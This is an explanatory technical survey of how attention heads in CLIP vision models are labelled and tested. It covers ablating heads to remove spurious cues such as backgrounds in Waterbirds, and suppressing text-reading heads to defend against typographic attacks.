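TextSpan can only label a head with sentences from its pool. If a head's output tracks how yellow an image is and the pool has no sentence about yellow, the algorithm picks the nearest alternative, perhaps one about a desert. It also doesn't check whether a sentence makes sense. The top description for L20.H3 is the garbled "Intrica wood carvingte", followed by places in Spain and French Polynesia.

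The way Gandelsman and colleagues extended the pool also affects the labels. A head can get five colour descriptions only if the pool has enough colours, so adding more makes a uniform list more likely. They did not add descriptions in this way for themes that nobody noticed at the start. When they used a pool of 28,767 sentences based on the ImageNet classes, short lists preserved more accuracy than before. With 60 descriptions the two pools did about equally well, as expected when 60 directions nearly fill the space.

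The labels also depend on which images are used, because variance depends on what the images show. "An image with dogs" is among the top five descriptions for at least four heads. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so the output of any head that responds differently to dogs will vary a lot on ImageNet. On photographs of buildings, the same head might get different descriptions.

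A person then has to summarise the list of descriptions as a label. L23.H10 is called a counting head, but three of its five top descriptions are about numbers rather than how many things are in the picture. "Numerals" would fit about as well as "counting", but only a counting head would be expected to respond to the number of dogs in a photograph of three dogs.

Many heads have lists of descriptions that no single label can summarize. The list for L22.H9 includes food, soap bubbles and a music performance, and the list for L21.H4 includes dogs, a bridge and the letter R. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or the head may have a role only in combination with others. *DeAR* (2026), which adapts CLIP models to new tasks, treats variety as a role in itself. It computes a "concept entropy" from each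 head's TextSpan list in the later layers of ViT-B/16, then classes low-entropy heads as specialists in one attribute and high-entropy heads as generalists. However, a head could also have high entropy because its real theme is missing from the pool, and the score can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

A text label may describe a head's variance well without identifying its function. Variance ignores sign, for example. "A charcoal gray color" is the top label for L22.H11, but the head might add that direction for grey images or subtract it for colourful ones. A head's output can also vary a lot without affecting the task. A label therefore doesn't show whether a head helps with the task, is irrelevant to it or interferes with it. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorts heads into these three groups by how suppressing them changes a transformer's performance, which improves when an interfering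 head is suppressed.

### Scoring the heads of six models

In a 2024 study, Madasu and colleagues also tried to measure how interpretable the heads of different CLIP models are. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six models, labelled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the rest from these examples. Their entanglement score measures how often heads share a label, so lower is better. Their association score is the fraction of heads with at least three descriptions that match the label, and they judged the matches by hand.

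A follow-up, *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), used five descriptions per head and replaced the human judges with three language models. A description counted as a match only if all three models agreed. The share of heads with at least three matches can be calculated from the published distribution and should be close to the association score.

| Model | Training data | Entanglement (2024) | Association (2024) | At least 3 of 5 match (2025) | All 5 match (2025) |
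|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.750 | 0.167 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 | 0.626 | 0.229 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.792 | 0.208 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 | 0.771 | 0.271 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.657 | 0.250 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 | 0.844 | 0.328 |

The 2024 study concluded that larger models are more interpretable, because both ViT-L/14 models have lower entanglement and higher association than the smaller ones. (It also says that OpenAI's larger model is more entangled than its smaller ones, but the scores show the opposite.) The follow-up only partly supports this conclusion, because among OpenAI's models, ViT-L/14 has the most heads with five matches but the fewest with at least three.

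The bigger problem is that the two studies got very different results. For the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, the share of heads with at least three matches rose from 17% to 77%, even though the follow-up required three judges to agree. The scores evidently depend heavily on how someone words the labels and judges the matches. Madasu and colleagues checked the language models' judgments against those of one of the researchers, using 100 descriptions from each of three models or fewer, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect). But this check only tests whether a description fits its label, not whether the label is informative.

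Some labels are too vague to be very informative. The follow-up gives L22.H5 of the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 a perfect score with the label "Visual". In Gandelsman and colleagues' run on this model, the head's descriptions included "Harmonious color scheme" and "An image of cheeks". Nearly any description of an image is visual, so a vague label can get a perfect score. The labels "Descriptions" and "Descriptive" also have perfect scores. Vague labels also affect the entanglement score, because two heads count as entangled if both are called "Locations", but not if one is called "Settings" instead.

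### Labelling directions inside a head

A head with 64 dimensions can represent more than one theme, so one label may be too coarse. *From Weights to Concepts* introduces SITH, a method that finds directions within a head from the model's weights instead of its outputs and labels each one separately. It applies singular value decomposition, which SINDER also uses, to the head's combined value and output matrix, giving 64 pairs of directions. For each pair, the head projects the incoming token onto $u_i$, scales the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes it along $v_i$. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 4,096 such pairs. SITH maps each $v_i$ into the shared space and describes it as a sum of a few concepts with non-negative weights.

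The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million terms. Picking the five nearest terms gives near-synonyms that miss part of the direction's content, while optimising only for accuracy gives unrelated terms. SITH's algorithm, COMP, balances the two. If $e$ is the part of the direction that the chosen concepts don't yet explain, COMP scores each new candidate $\gamma$ by

$$\text{score}(\gamma) = e\cdot\gamma + \lambda\cdot(\text{average similarity of } \gamma \text{ to the concepts already chosen})$$

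Suppose "grass green" is already on the list and $\lambda = 0.3$. "Hiking" has a dot product of 0.20 with the remainder and a similarity of 0.1 to "grass green", so it scores 0.23. "Mint green" has values of 0.18 and 0.7, so it scores 0.39. COMP picks "mint green", although "hiking" would explain slightly more of the remainder. The similarity term therefore makes COMP's lists more coherent, so a coherent list is not independent evidence that the direction has a single meaning.

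Agreement with TextSpan is more convincing, because TextSpan used image data to choose its descriptions from a different pool. The table compares published examples for three heads of the same model.

| Head | Concepts for one direction (SITH) | Descriptions of the whole head (TextSpan) |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H7 | "late december", "winterwear", "winter buds" | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves" |
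| L20.H4 | "two girls", "two combatants", "comedy duos" | "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" |
| L21.H11 | "ocean beach", "surf culture", "southern california" | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |

In each case, SITH's direction is a narrower version of the head's theme: winter within the seasons, pairs within counting, and the Californian coast within places. These are selected examples, and both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder, so errors in the encoder could cause the same mistakes in both.

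*From Weights to Concepts* also tests the labels more broadly. Replacing the last layer's directions with their reconstructions from concepts hardly changed zero-shot accuracy on several datasets, although even 50 concepts did not reconstruct any direction perfectly. A vision-language model also rated how well each label matched the images closest to its direction. SITH's labels got high ratings. TextSpan's labels were coarser, whether they came from its own pool or from ConceptNet, partly because TextSpan describes a whole head and SITH only one direction in it.

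SITH finds the directions without images but still uses some image data. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so SITH subtracts the average of each kind before comparing them, and it computes the image average from a set of 12 million captioned pictures. TextSpan doesn't need this correction because a constant offset doesn't affect variance.

Labels derived from weights may also fail to reflect what a head does on real images. A direction with a large singular value may matter little if images rarely contain the feature that the head reads along $u_i$, or if the head doesn't attend to the patches containing it. The sign of the direction is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged. A sum of concepts with non-negative coefficients describes only one end of the direction, and the head may write towards the other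 end for many images.

### Neuron–head pairs in ResNet-based CLIP

Whole heads are harder to label in a CLIP model based on a ResNet, because the 48 heads in its single, final attention layer must handle everything CLIP recognises. When Bu and Gandelsman applied TextSpan to head 21, its descriptions were "slr", "vantage" and "jetta". They therefore labelled the neuron–head pairs described in the previous section, each of which has a single direction. They approximated each direction with a weighted sum of words from a pool of 30,000, allowing negative weights.

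For neuron 624 and head 21, the largest weights were 2.64 for "butterfly", −1.17 for "roses" and 0.91 for "grizzlies". "Butterfly" fits, but this pair responds mostly to butterflies on clothing, and the description contains no word for clothing. The pair's direction was also far more similar to the text "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". The label therefore omits what distinguishes the pair from its neuron. Bu and Gandelsman found such distinctions by having ChatGPT compare the top images for pairs and neurons, and then looking at the images themselves.

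The labels are still useful in aggregate. In a dataset of car photographs, researchers took the five pairs whose directions best matched the word "yellow" and measured their share of the output for cars from different years. This share had an average correlation of 0.85 with the true presence of yellow, and the same procedure for "convertible" gave 0.71. Pairs chosen by class name also helped divide photographs into labelled regions, with an overlap score of 26.2% on PASCAL Context, compared with 22.8% for MaskCLIP on the same network.

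### Models without a text encoder

DINO, DeiT and Swin have no text encoder, so their heads' outputs can't be compared with sentences directly. Balasubramanian and colleagues translate them into CLIP's space first. Their method, CompAlign, learns a separate linear map $f_i$ for each component's contribution $c_i$, using images without labels. It minimises

$$1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\ z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert$$

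averaged over images. The first part makes the translated contributions add up to something close to CLIP's own embedding of the image. The second part pushes each map towards a pure rotation, which preserves lengths. Without it, a map could stretch a minor aspect of a head's output until it looked like the head's main role.

They tested the translation on DeiT-B/16, whose classifier has one vector for each ImageNet class in the model's own space, so TextSpan can label its components with class names without translation. After translation, an average of 18.5% of a component's ten labels exactly matched the originals, compared with 15.5% without the rotation constraint and 8% with a single map for all components. Random labels would match about 1% of the time, so the translation does better than chance, but most labels change. One component's original labels were indoor items such as "wardrobe"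 and "medicine cabinet". Its translated labels included "bathtub" and "dining table", but also "red wolf" and "snorkel".

Balasubramanian and colleagues also concluded that fixed labels don't suit many models. Several components often encode the same property, and individual components of Swin and MaxViT don't respond strongly to any property, though combinations of them do. The researchers therefore score every component for every property. To score "location", for example, they take the text vectors of "beach", "forest", "desert" and a few other places, project both the component's contribution and the full embedding onto the space these vectors span, and calculate how strongly the two projections correlate across images.

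They compared the resulting rankings with how closely each component's similarity to the texts followed CLIP's own. Across five models, the average rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.85 when ranking components for a property and 0.53 to 0.72 when ranking properties for a component. So it is easier to find the components that matter for a property, such as location, than to say what a given component mainly does. Both rankings use the translated vectors, so this test can't reveal errors in the translation.

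Image retrieval is a check that relies less on the translation. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose components by score, then used them to compare images in the model's own space. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components returned leopards and the "fabric" components returned bags of similar glossy material. The specialisation therefore comes from the model itself, not the translation, though the researchers tuned the number of components for each image.

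### Testing a label by intervening

If a head's label is right, removing the head should damage the ability that the label names and leave other abilities mostly intact. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) applies this standard to models that answer questions about images. It ranks heads by how much attention they give to the relevant region. Attention to the right region doesn't show that the model needs the head, so the paper then masks the top-ranked heads and measures the loss of accuracy.

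Madasu and colleagues' 2025 follow-up has the most direct test of text labels. When the researchers set the attention weights of location heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to zero, the model's accuracy at identifying a photograph's country from 211 options fell from 22.81% to 14.09%. Removing heads with unrelated labels made little difference. The evidence for object heads is much weaker. Removing them from a ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy on a test of everyday objects from 87.6% to 86.0%, while removing location heads lowered it to 87.0% and removing colour heads lowered it to 87.2%.

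They also compared the heads whose five descriptions all matched their label with those that had at most one match. Removing the ten consistent heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 68.2% to 51.7%, while removing the four inconsistent ones lowered it only to 65.4%. Removing equal numbers of random heads also did less damage than removing the consistent ones, and this comparison is fairer because the group sizes match. In the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, however, removing the inconsistent heads left lower accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 (75.4%) than removing the consistent ones (78.9%), so a head without a clear label can evidently still matter.

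An intervention can also remove a specific error. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched without text descriptions for heads that respond to writing in images. They trained small networks to split each head's output into separate features. A feature for cats activates on images that CLIP represents similarly, while a feature for a word activates on images that have little in common except the writing. They also pasted text into images and measured how much the patches containing it contributed to each feature.

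They then shifted the attention of the most strongly text-related heads from the patches to [CLS]. Across five CLIP models and four sets of images with misleading words, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 1%. Both results matched what they had predicted from the role assigned to these heads. They left heads with intermediate scores unlabelled, which seems wiser than labelling every head.

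A thorough test of L22.H11 as a colour head would start by changing only the paint in photographs of cars, which should change the head's output more than changing the car's shape or background does. Copying the head's output from a photograph of a red car into the calculation for a grey one should raise the score for "a red car" more than the score for "a large car". Mean-ablating the head should make CLIP worse at naming colours but not at counting, and mean-ablating L23.H10 should do the opposite. For L23.H10, comparing a photograph of three dogs with one of a sign showing a 3 would also help.

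## Can a spurious cue be removed by switching off attention heads?

Switching off attention heads can partly remove a spurious cue. If some of CLIP's heads mainly carry information about the background, replacing their contributions with averages reduces the background's influence on the answer. In three CLIP models, this raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of bird photographs by 6 to 25 percentage points without any training. But the gain varies a lot between models, and accuracy can fall on images where the background is helpful. Retraining a small classifier works better when labelled images are available.

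### How an average hides the worst group

The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and the background is a spurious cue. These made-up counts show why average accuracy is a poor measure of the problem:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
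|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Waterbird on land | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 928 | 92.8% |

The average looks good because 90% of the images have a matching background. A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would be right 900 times out of 1,000. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is 40% in the table and would be 0% for the background classifier.

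*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses the Waterbirds test set, in which half of the 5,794 images have a mismatched background. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so any reliance on the background comes from its original training on captioned images.

### Removing location heads by hand

Gandelsman and colleagues read the text descriptions TextSpan had assigned to each head and picked out all heads that seemed to be about places. They mean-ablated the direct contributions of these heads and repeated the zero-shot classification. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best trial. The table gives accuracy in percent.

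| Model | Worst group: original | Random heads, best trial | Location heads | All images: original | Location heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 84.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 | 84.1 |

In ViT-L/14, removing the location heads raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points, 15.2 more than the best random trial. The advantage over removing random heads was only 5 to 6 points in the other two models.

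One reason that removing random heads helps is that information about places is spread across many heads. In ViT-L/14, at least a dozen of the 64 heads in the last four layers have three or more places among their top five descriptions. Ten heads drawn at random from those layers would include about two of these on average.

Some heads also lower a model's performance on a task. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off CLIP's heads one at a time and measured how well the model retrieved matching images and texts. Switching off a single harmful head raised average recall by up to 1.2%, and switching off all the harmful heads raised it further.

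Picking the best of several trials also makes random ablation look better than it is. Liu and colleagues ran twenty random trials per model when defending CLIP against misleading text in images. The average trial lowered accuracy in three of the five models, but the best one raised it by at least 11.7 points in every model. The random column in the table is therefore probably a harder baseline to beat than a typical random trial would be.

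### What happened to the other groups

Gandelsman and colleagues also published the results for each group, before and after removing the location heads:

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
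| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Both mismatched groups improved in every model. Waterbirds on water got worse in every model, as one would expect if the water had been helping.

The table also shows why ViT-H/14 gained so little. Its worst group is waterbirds on land, whereas the other two models do worst on landbirds on water. Removing the location heads still made ViT-H/14 less dependent on the background. The gap between landbirds on land and landbirds on water shrank from 25.4 to 10.1 points, and the corresponding gap for waterbirds shrank from 32.6 to 19.0.

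But ViT-H/14 also predicts "landbird" too often on both backgrounds. Averaged over the two backgrounds, its accuracy on waterbirds was 53.5% before the ablation and 52.8% afterwards, while its accuracy on landbirds rose from 83.7% to 93.0%. Removing information about places can't correct this general bias towards "landbird". Adding a constant to the "waterbird" score might help more.

### Finding the heads automatically

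Reading descriptions for every head is slow, and people may disagree about what a list means. Yeo and colleagues replaced this step with a method called Locate-Then-Correct. It starts by measuring how much each head favours one class over the other. If $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $t_y$ and $t_{\bar y}$ are the text vectors of the two classes, the score is

$$V_{l,h} = c_{l,h}\cdot t_y - c_{l,h}\cdot t_{\bar y}$$

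For each image, the method keeps only the head that contributes most to the decision. It then looks only at mismatched images, such as waterbirds on land, where the bird and the background point to different answers. A head that dominates more often when the model is wrong probably carries the background cue, while one that dominates more often when the model is right probably carries information about the bird.

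Suppose head A dominates in 60% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the right ones, while head B dominates in 10% of the wrong ones and 55% of the right ones. The differences are +0.40 for A and −0.45 for B, so A counts as a spurious head and B as a class head. To filter out noise, a difference must exceed 1 divided by the number of heads that ever dominate, which is 0.1 for ten heads.

The correction has two parts. Yeo and colleagues mean-ablate the spurious heads, though setting them to zero worked equally well. They then strengthen the class heads. For this they ask GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and turn each difference into a direction $u$ by subtracting one text vector from the other. The output $z$ of each class head becomes

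$$z + \frac{z\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u$$

which doubles the part of the output that lies along $u$. If $u$ is (1, 0), an output of (3, 1) becomes (6, 1).

Yeo and colleagues tested the parts separately and together on OpenCLIP models. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Intervention | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablating location heads chosen by hand | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
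| Ablating spurious heads only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthening class heads only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, with inferred group labels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

The full method clearly beats hand-picked ablation, but most of its gain comes from strengthening the class heads. In ViT-L/14, the method's ablation step alone gained only 7.3 points, less than half the gain from removing the hand-picked heads. The method identified just one spurious head in this model, so this step probably left a lot of background information in place.

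The hand-picked ablation also scored lower here than in the original study, at 61.8% instead of 72.9% for ViT-L/14. The unmodified ViT-H/14 scored higher, at 50.3% instead of 37.2%. Different prompts or choices of heads could explain these discrepancies. Since scores vary this much between studies, differences of a few points between methods from separate papers mean little.

Locate-Then-Correct requires knowing which images are mismatched. When Yeo and colleagues used CLIP to infer the groups, the two larger models did slightly better than with the true labels, but ViT-B/16 lost about half the benefit. They also report that 20% of the labels can be enough to find the best heads. Restricting the choice of heads to mismatched images matters more. When they used all images to choose the heads in ViT-B/16, the method mixed up class heads and spurious ones, and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%.

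### Heads for a background and heads for an association

Yeo and colleagues identified L23.H14 as the spurious head in ViT-L/14. Its top TextSpan descriptions include "An image with dogs", "Majestic soaring birds" and "Picture with boats", so anyone looking for location heads would have missed it.

They suggest that such heads link a background to a kind of bird, rather than representing the background alone. To check this, they repeated the search with CLIP classifying the background instead of the bird. This search found other heads, such as L22.H2 in ViT-L/14, whose descriptions are about parks, streets and lakes. Ablating these heads damaged CLIP's ability to name the background much more than ablating the spurious heads did.

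They also compared the heads' outputs with the words in each image's caption. Class heads matched words such as "tern" and "gull", background heads matched words such as "forest" and "beach", and the spurious heads matched both kinds. This fits their explanation, but a head that carries two unrelated features would produce the same result.

The distinction matters because someone may want CLIP to stop using water as evidence for waterbirds but still find pictures of lakes, and removing every location head impairs its use of water for both tasks.

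### Animals in unusual places, and gender

CounterAnimal is a harder test. It uses real photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. It covers 45 kinds of animal, but the model must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads they found on Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy on the photographs with uncommon surroundings.

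| Intervention | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| Ablating location heads chosen by hand | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

Removing the location heads made all three models worse, even on images where the background is misleading. With 1,000 classes, a location head may also help rule out hundreds of wrong answers. Locate-Then-Correct avoided this loss but gained at most 1.1 points, far less than it gained on Waterbirds. The published accuracy gaps between common and uncommon surroundings add no information, because every gap uses the original model's accuracy in common surroundings.

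To test gender bias, Yeo and colleagues used generated images of men and women in 177 occupations. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between the genders. In the ten most biased occupations, this difference fell from 74.0 to 10.0 points in ViT-B/16, from 54.7 to 18.0 in ViT-L/14 and from 67.7 to 27.4 in ViT-H/14. Inferring the groups worked as well as using true labels, because CLIP identified gender correctly 99% of the time.

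Ablation alone reduced bias much less, leaving 43.9, 43.7 and 59.5 points. Applying both steps to random heads left only 30.5, 35.3 and 33.4 points, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right heads. The measure can also be misleading, since a model that is equally bad at recognising male and female lawyers has no bias by this definition.

Ablating the same gender heads also had some effect on another dataset, FairFace, a set of face photographs. When CLIP searches it for "a photo of an evil person" and similar phrases, one gender can dominate the results. Ablation lowered a measure of this skew from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B/16, but only from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L/14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H/14.

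### Misleading text in images

Two 2026 papers from the same group look for the attention heads that process written words in an image, to keep those words from misleading CLIP about what the image shows. The July paper, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues), does this without training.

The researchers add text to the margins of unlabelled images, so they know which patches contain it. For each head in the last 20% of layers, they draw many random directions $u$ and measure the head's output along each one. If $a_j$ is the attention that [CLS] gives to token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value vector, the output along $u$ is

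$$F = \sum_j a_j\,(v_j\cdot u)$$

The effect of slightly raising the attention score of token $j$, before the softmax, is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j\cdot u - F)$$

Suppose a text patch and an ordinary patch each have an attention weight of 0.5, and their value vectors score 3 and 1 along $u$. Then $F$ is 2, and the effects are +0.5 for the text patch and −0.5 for the ordinary one, so this direction responds to the text.

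The researchers keep only positive effects and average them separately over text patches and other patches. A head's score is the text average divided by the sum of both averages. If the averages are 0.08 and 0.02, the score is 0.8. Heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average count as text-reading heads. In these heads, the researchers move all of [CLS]'s attention from the patches to [CLS] itself. Finding the heads takes 1,280 images and less than a minute on one GPU.

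Random directions work because a head has so few dimensions that, among many random directions, some will lie close enough to a "text" direction to respond clearly to writing. In the full residual stream, signals from all the other heads would obscure this response.

The November paper by Liu and colleagues instead trains small networks to split each head's output into features. The table compares the two approaches on five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. It gives the average accuracy at naming the object before and after the intervention. Of the four test sets, RTA-100 has 1,000 images with misleading text. Disentangling and PAINT each contain fewer than 200 photographs, mostly of household objects with sticky notes. For the fourth, the researchers used an image editor to add objects such as neon signs and billboards to ImageNet pictures.

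| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet with added text | Ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July: random directions | 55.1 → 71.7 | 51.3 → 78.7 | 54.8 → 74.7 | 57.7 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 81.0 |
| November: trained features | 55.1 → 69.9 | 45.6 → 82.4 | 55.1 → 70.9 | 57.7 → 75.3 | 81.5 → 80.5 |
| November: only when needed | 55.1 → 67.7 | 45.6 → 76.8 | 55.1 → 68.4 | 57.7 → 74.8 | 81.5 → 81.4 |

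These are large gains for a small loss on ordinary images. Random directions did about as well as trained features, so the extra training seems unnecessary if robustness is the only goal. In the July tests, both comparison methods did worse. On RTA-100, Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token for CLIP's text prompts, averaged 63.6%, and Dyslexify, which searches for text-reading heads one at a time, averaged 67.0%.

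With trained features, ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points on ordinary images, well above the average loss. This led Liu and colleagues to measure the length of each selected head's contribution to [CLS] on ordinary images, then switch the head off only for images where its contribution is unusually long. For example, if the average length is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a contribution of 2.8 is 1.6 standard deviations above average, so with a threshold of 1, they would switch the head off for that image. The method reduced ViT-bigG/14's loss to 0.4 points but gave up some of the robustness.

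Several heads contribute to reading text. In ViT-H/14, the July method normally selects 15 heads and raises accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to about 76%. With a stricter threshold, it selects four heads and accuracy rises only to 66.5%.

The selected heads respond to the shape of writing rather than its meaning, since scrambled letters gave nearly the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16. Some of that model's heads also respond to plain borders. Switching off the selected heads should make CLIP worse at reading signs and labels, but neither paper measures this. Handwriting and heavily distorted letters might get past the defence.

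The gains nearly disappear in larger systems that answer questions about images. In July, the average improvement was 1.0 to 1.6 points for three Qwen3-VL models, 1.5 to 1.7 for two Gemma 3 models and at most 0.2 for two InternVL3.5 models. In November, switching off random heads in Gemma 3 worked as well as switching off the selected ones on the easy and medium questions, with a clear difference only on the hardest ones. The language model in these systems receives all the patch tokens, so text can affect the answer through many more paths than in CLIP.

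### What can go wrong

All of these methods require someone to decide which cue is unwanted. Yeo and colleagues don't need group labels, but they still have to tell CLIP to look for land and water backgrounds. Heatmaps can help to discover a cue if it occupies its own region of the image. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) found that background patches matched the text better than the bird did in every Waterbirds group. The order was reversed on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the spurious cue is part of the person, so a check for influential backgrounds would miss it.

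A head is also a coarse unit to remove. L23.H14 responds to dogs, birds and boats, so ablating it removes more than one association. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removes smaller features instead. It trains networks that rewrite CLIP's internal activity as separate features across its layers, then mean-ablates the features specific to water or land. With a linear classifier on CLIP ViT-B/32, this raised accuracy for waterbirds on land by 23%, compared with 5% for features from a sparse autoencoder. The paper calls waterbirds on land the worst group but doesn't report results for landbirds on water, the group on which the original ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 did worst.

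Its features are also removed while the model runs, so later layers respond to the change. The Waterbirds ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues and by Yeo and colleagues change only direct contributions. If an earlier layer has copied information about water into the bird's patches, a class head can still pick it up from there. This may be one reason why, after its location heads were ablated, ViT-L/14 was still 22 points less accurate on landbirds over water than on landbirds over land.

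The background can also be useful evidence, because most waterbirds are near water. If 95% of birds appear against a matching background, then based on the group results above, removing the location heads from ViT-B/16 would lower its accuracy on waterbirds from 85.0% to 80.6%, and on landbirds from 93.6% to 92.5%. ViT-L/14 would lose 0.4 points on waterbirds and gain 1.4 on landbirds. Whether ablation is worthwhile therefore depends on how common mismatched images are in use and how serious errors on them would be.

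Yeo and colleagues argue that strengthening the class heads avoids this trade-off. In their two larger models, the margin in favour of the right answer grew for both matched and mismatched images. They do not report this for ViT-B/16.

### Compared with projection and retraining

Projection methods remove a direction from an embedding instead of a head. Roboshot uses a language model to identify harmful concepts, such as types of background, then projects them out of the image embedding and strengthens helpful concepts. Ortho-Cali changes the text embeddings so that phrases like "a waterbird on land" and "a waterbird on water" are close together. These methods remove the cue whichever head it came from, but they also remove any useful information along the same direction.

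Retraining methods change the classifier. Yeo and colleagues compared both kinds with their own method on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Trains a classifier or adapter? | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roboshot | No | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Ortho-Cali | No | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | No | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Ordinary training | Yes | 35.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
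| Just Train Twice | Yes | 72.3 | 81.6 | 85.7 |
| Contrastive Adapters | Yes | 83.2 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| Just Train Twice, then Locate-Then-Correct | Yes | 86.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

Ortho-Cali nearly matched Locate-Then-Correct in ViT-L/14 but failed badly in ViT-H/14. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) used another projection method to remove background concepts from the whole embedding, which raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. So a gain of this size doesn't require working on single heads.

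The best evidence for working on single heads comes from strengthening directions rather than from ablation. When Yeo and colleagues strengthened bird-related directions in the whole image embedding, worst-group accuracy was 45.6%, 45.2% and 42.8% in the three models. When they strengthened the same directions only in the class heads, it was 67.3%, 72.9% and 69.7%. In the whole embedding, a direction meant to describe waterbirds probably also picks up some of the water.

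Retraining on images that contain the same bias can lower a model's score. Ordinary training left ViT-B/16 below its zero-shot score of 49.7% because the classifier learned to use the background. Just Train Twice counters this by repeating the difficult examples many times. To apply it, Yeo and colleagues used CLIP to infer which images were mismatched and gave those up to 100 times the weight.

Other retraining methods score higher still, though with different networks. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) lists 88.9% for AFR, an existing method, on a convolutional CLIP model. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 92.5% with a ResNet-50. Its method generates versions of each training image with random backgrounds, then trains the network to represent them alike. Without the second step, the score was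 89.6%.

For a known cue and a fixed set of classes, retraining is therefore the better choice if suitable images are available. Correcting heads is more useful when there are no such images, or as a supplement to retraining. Applying Locate-Then-Correct after Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by another 14.1 points in ViT-B/16, 8.0 in ViT-L/14 and 3.4 in ViT-H/14.
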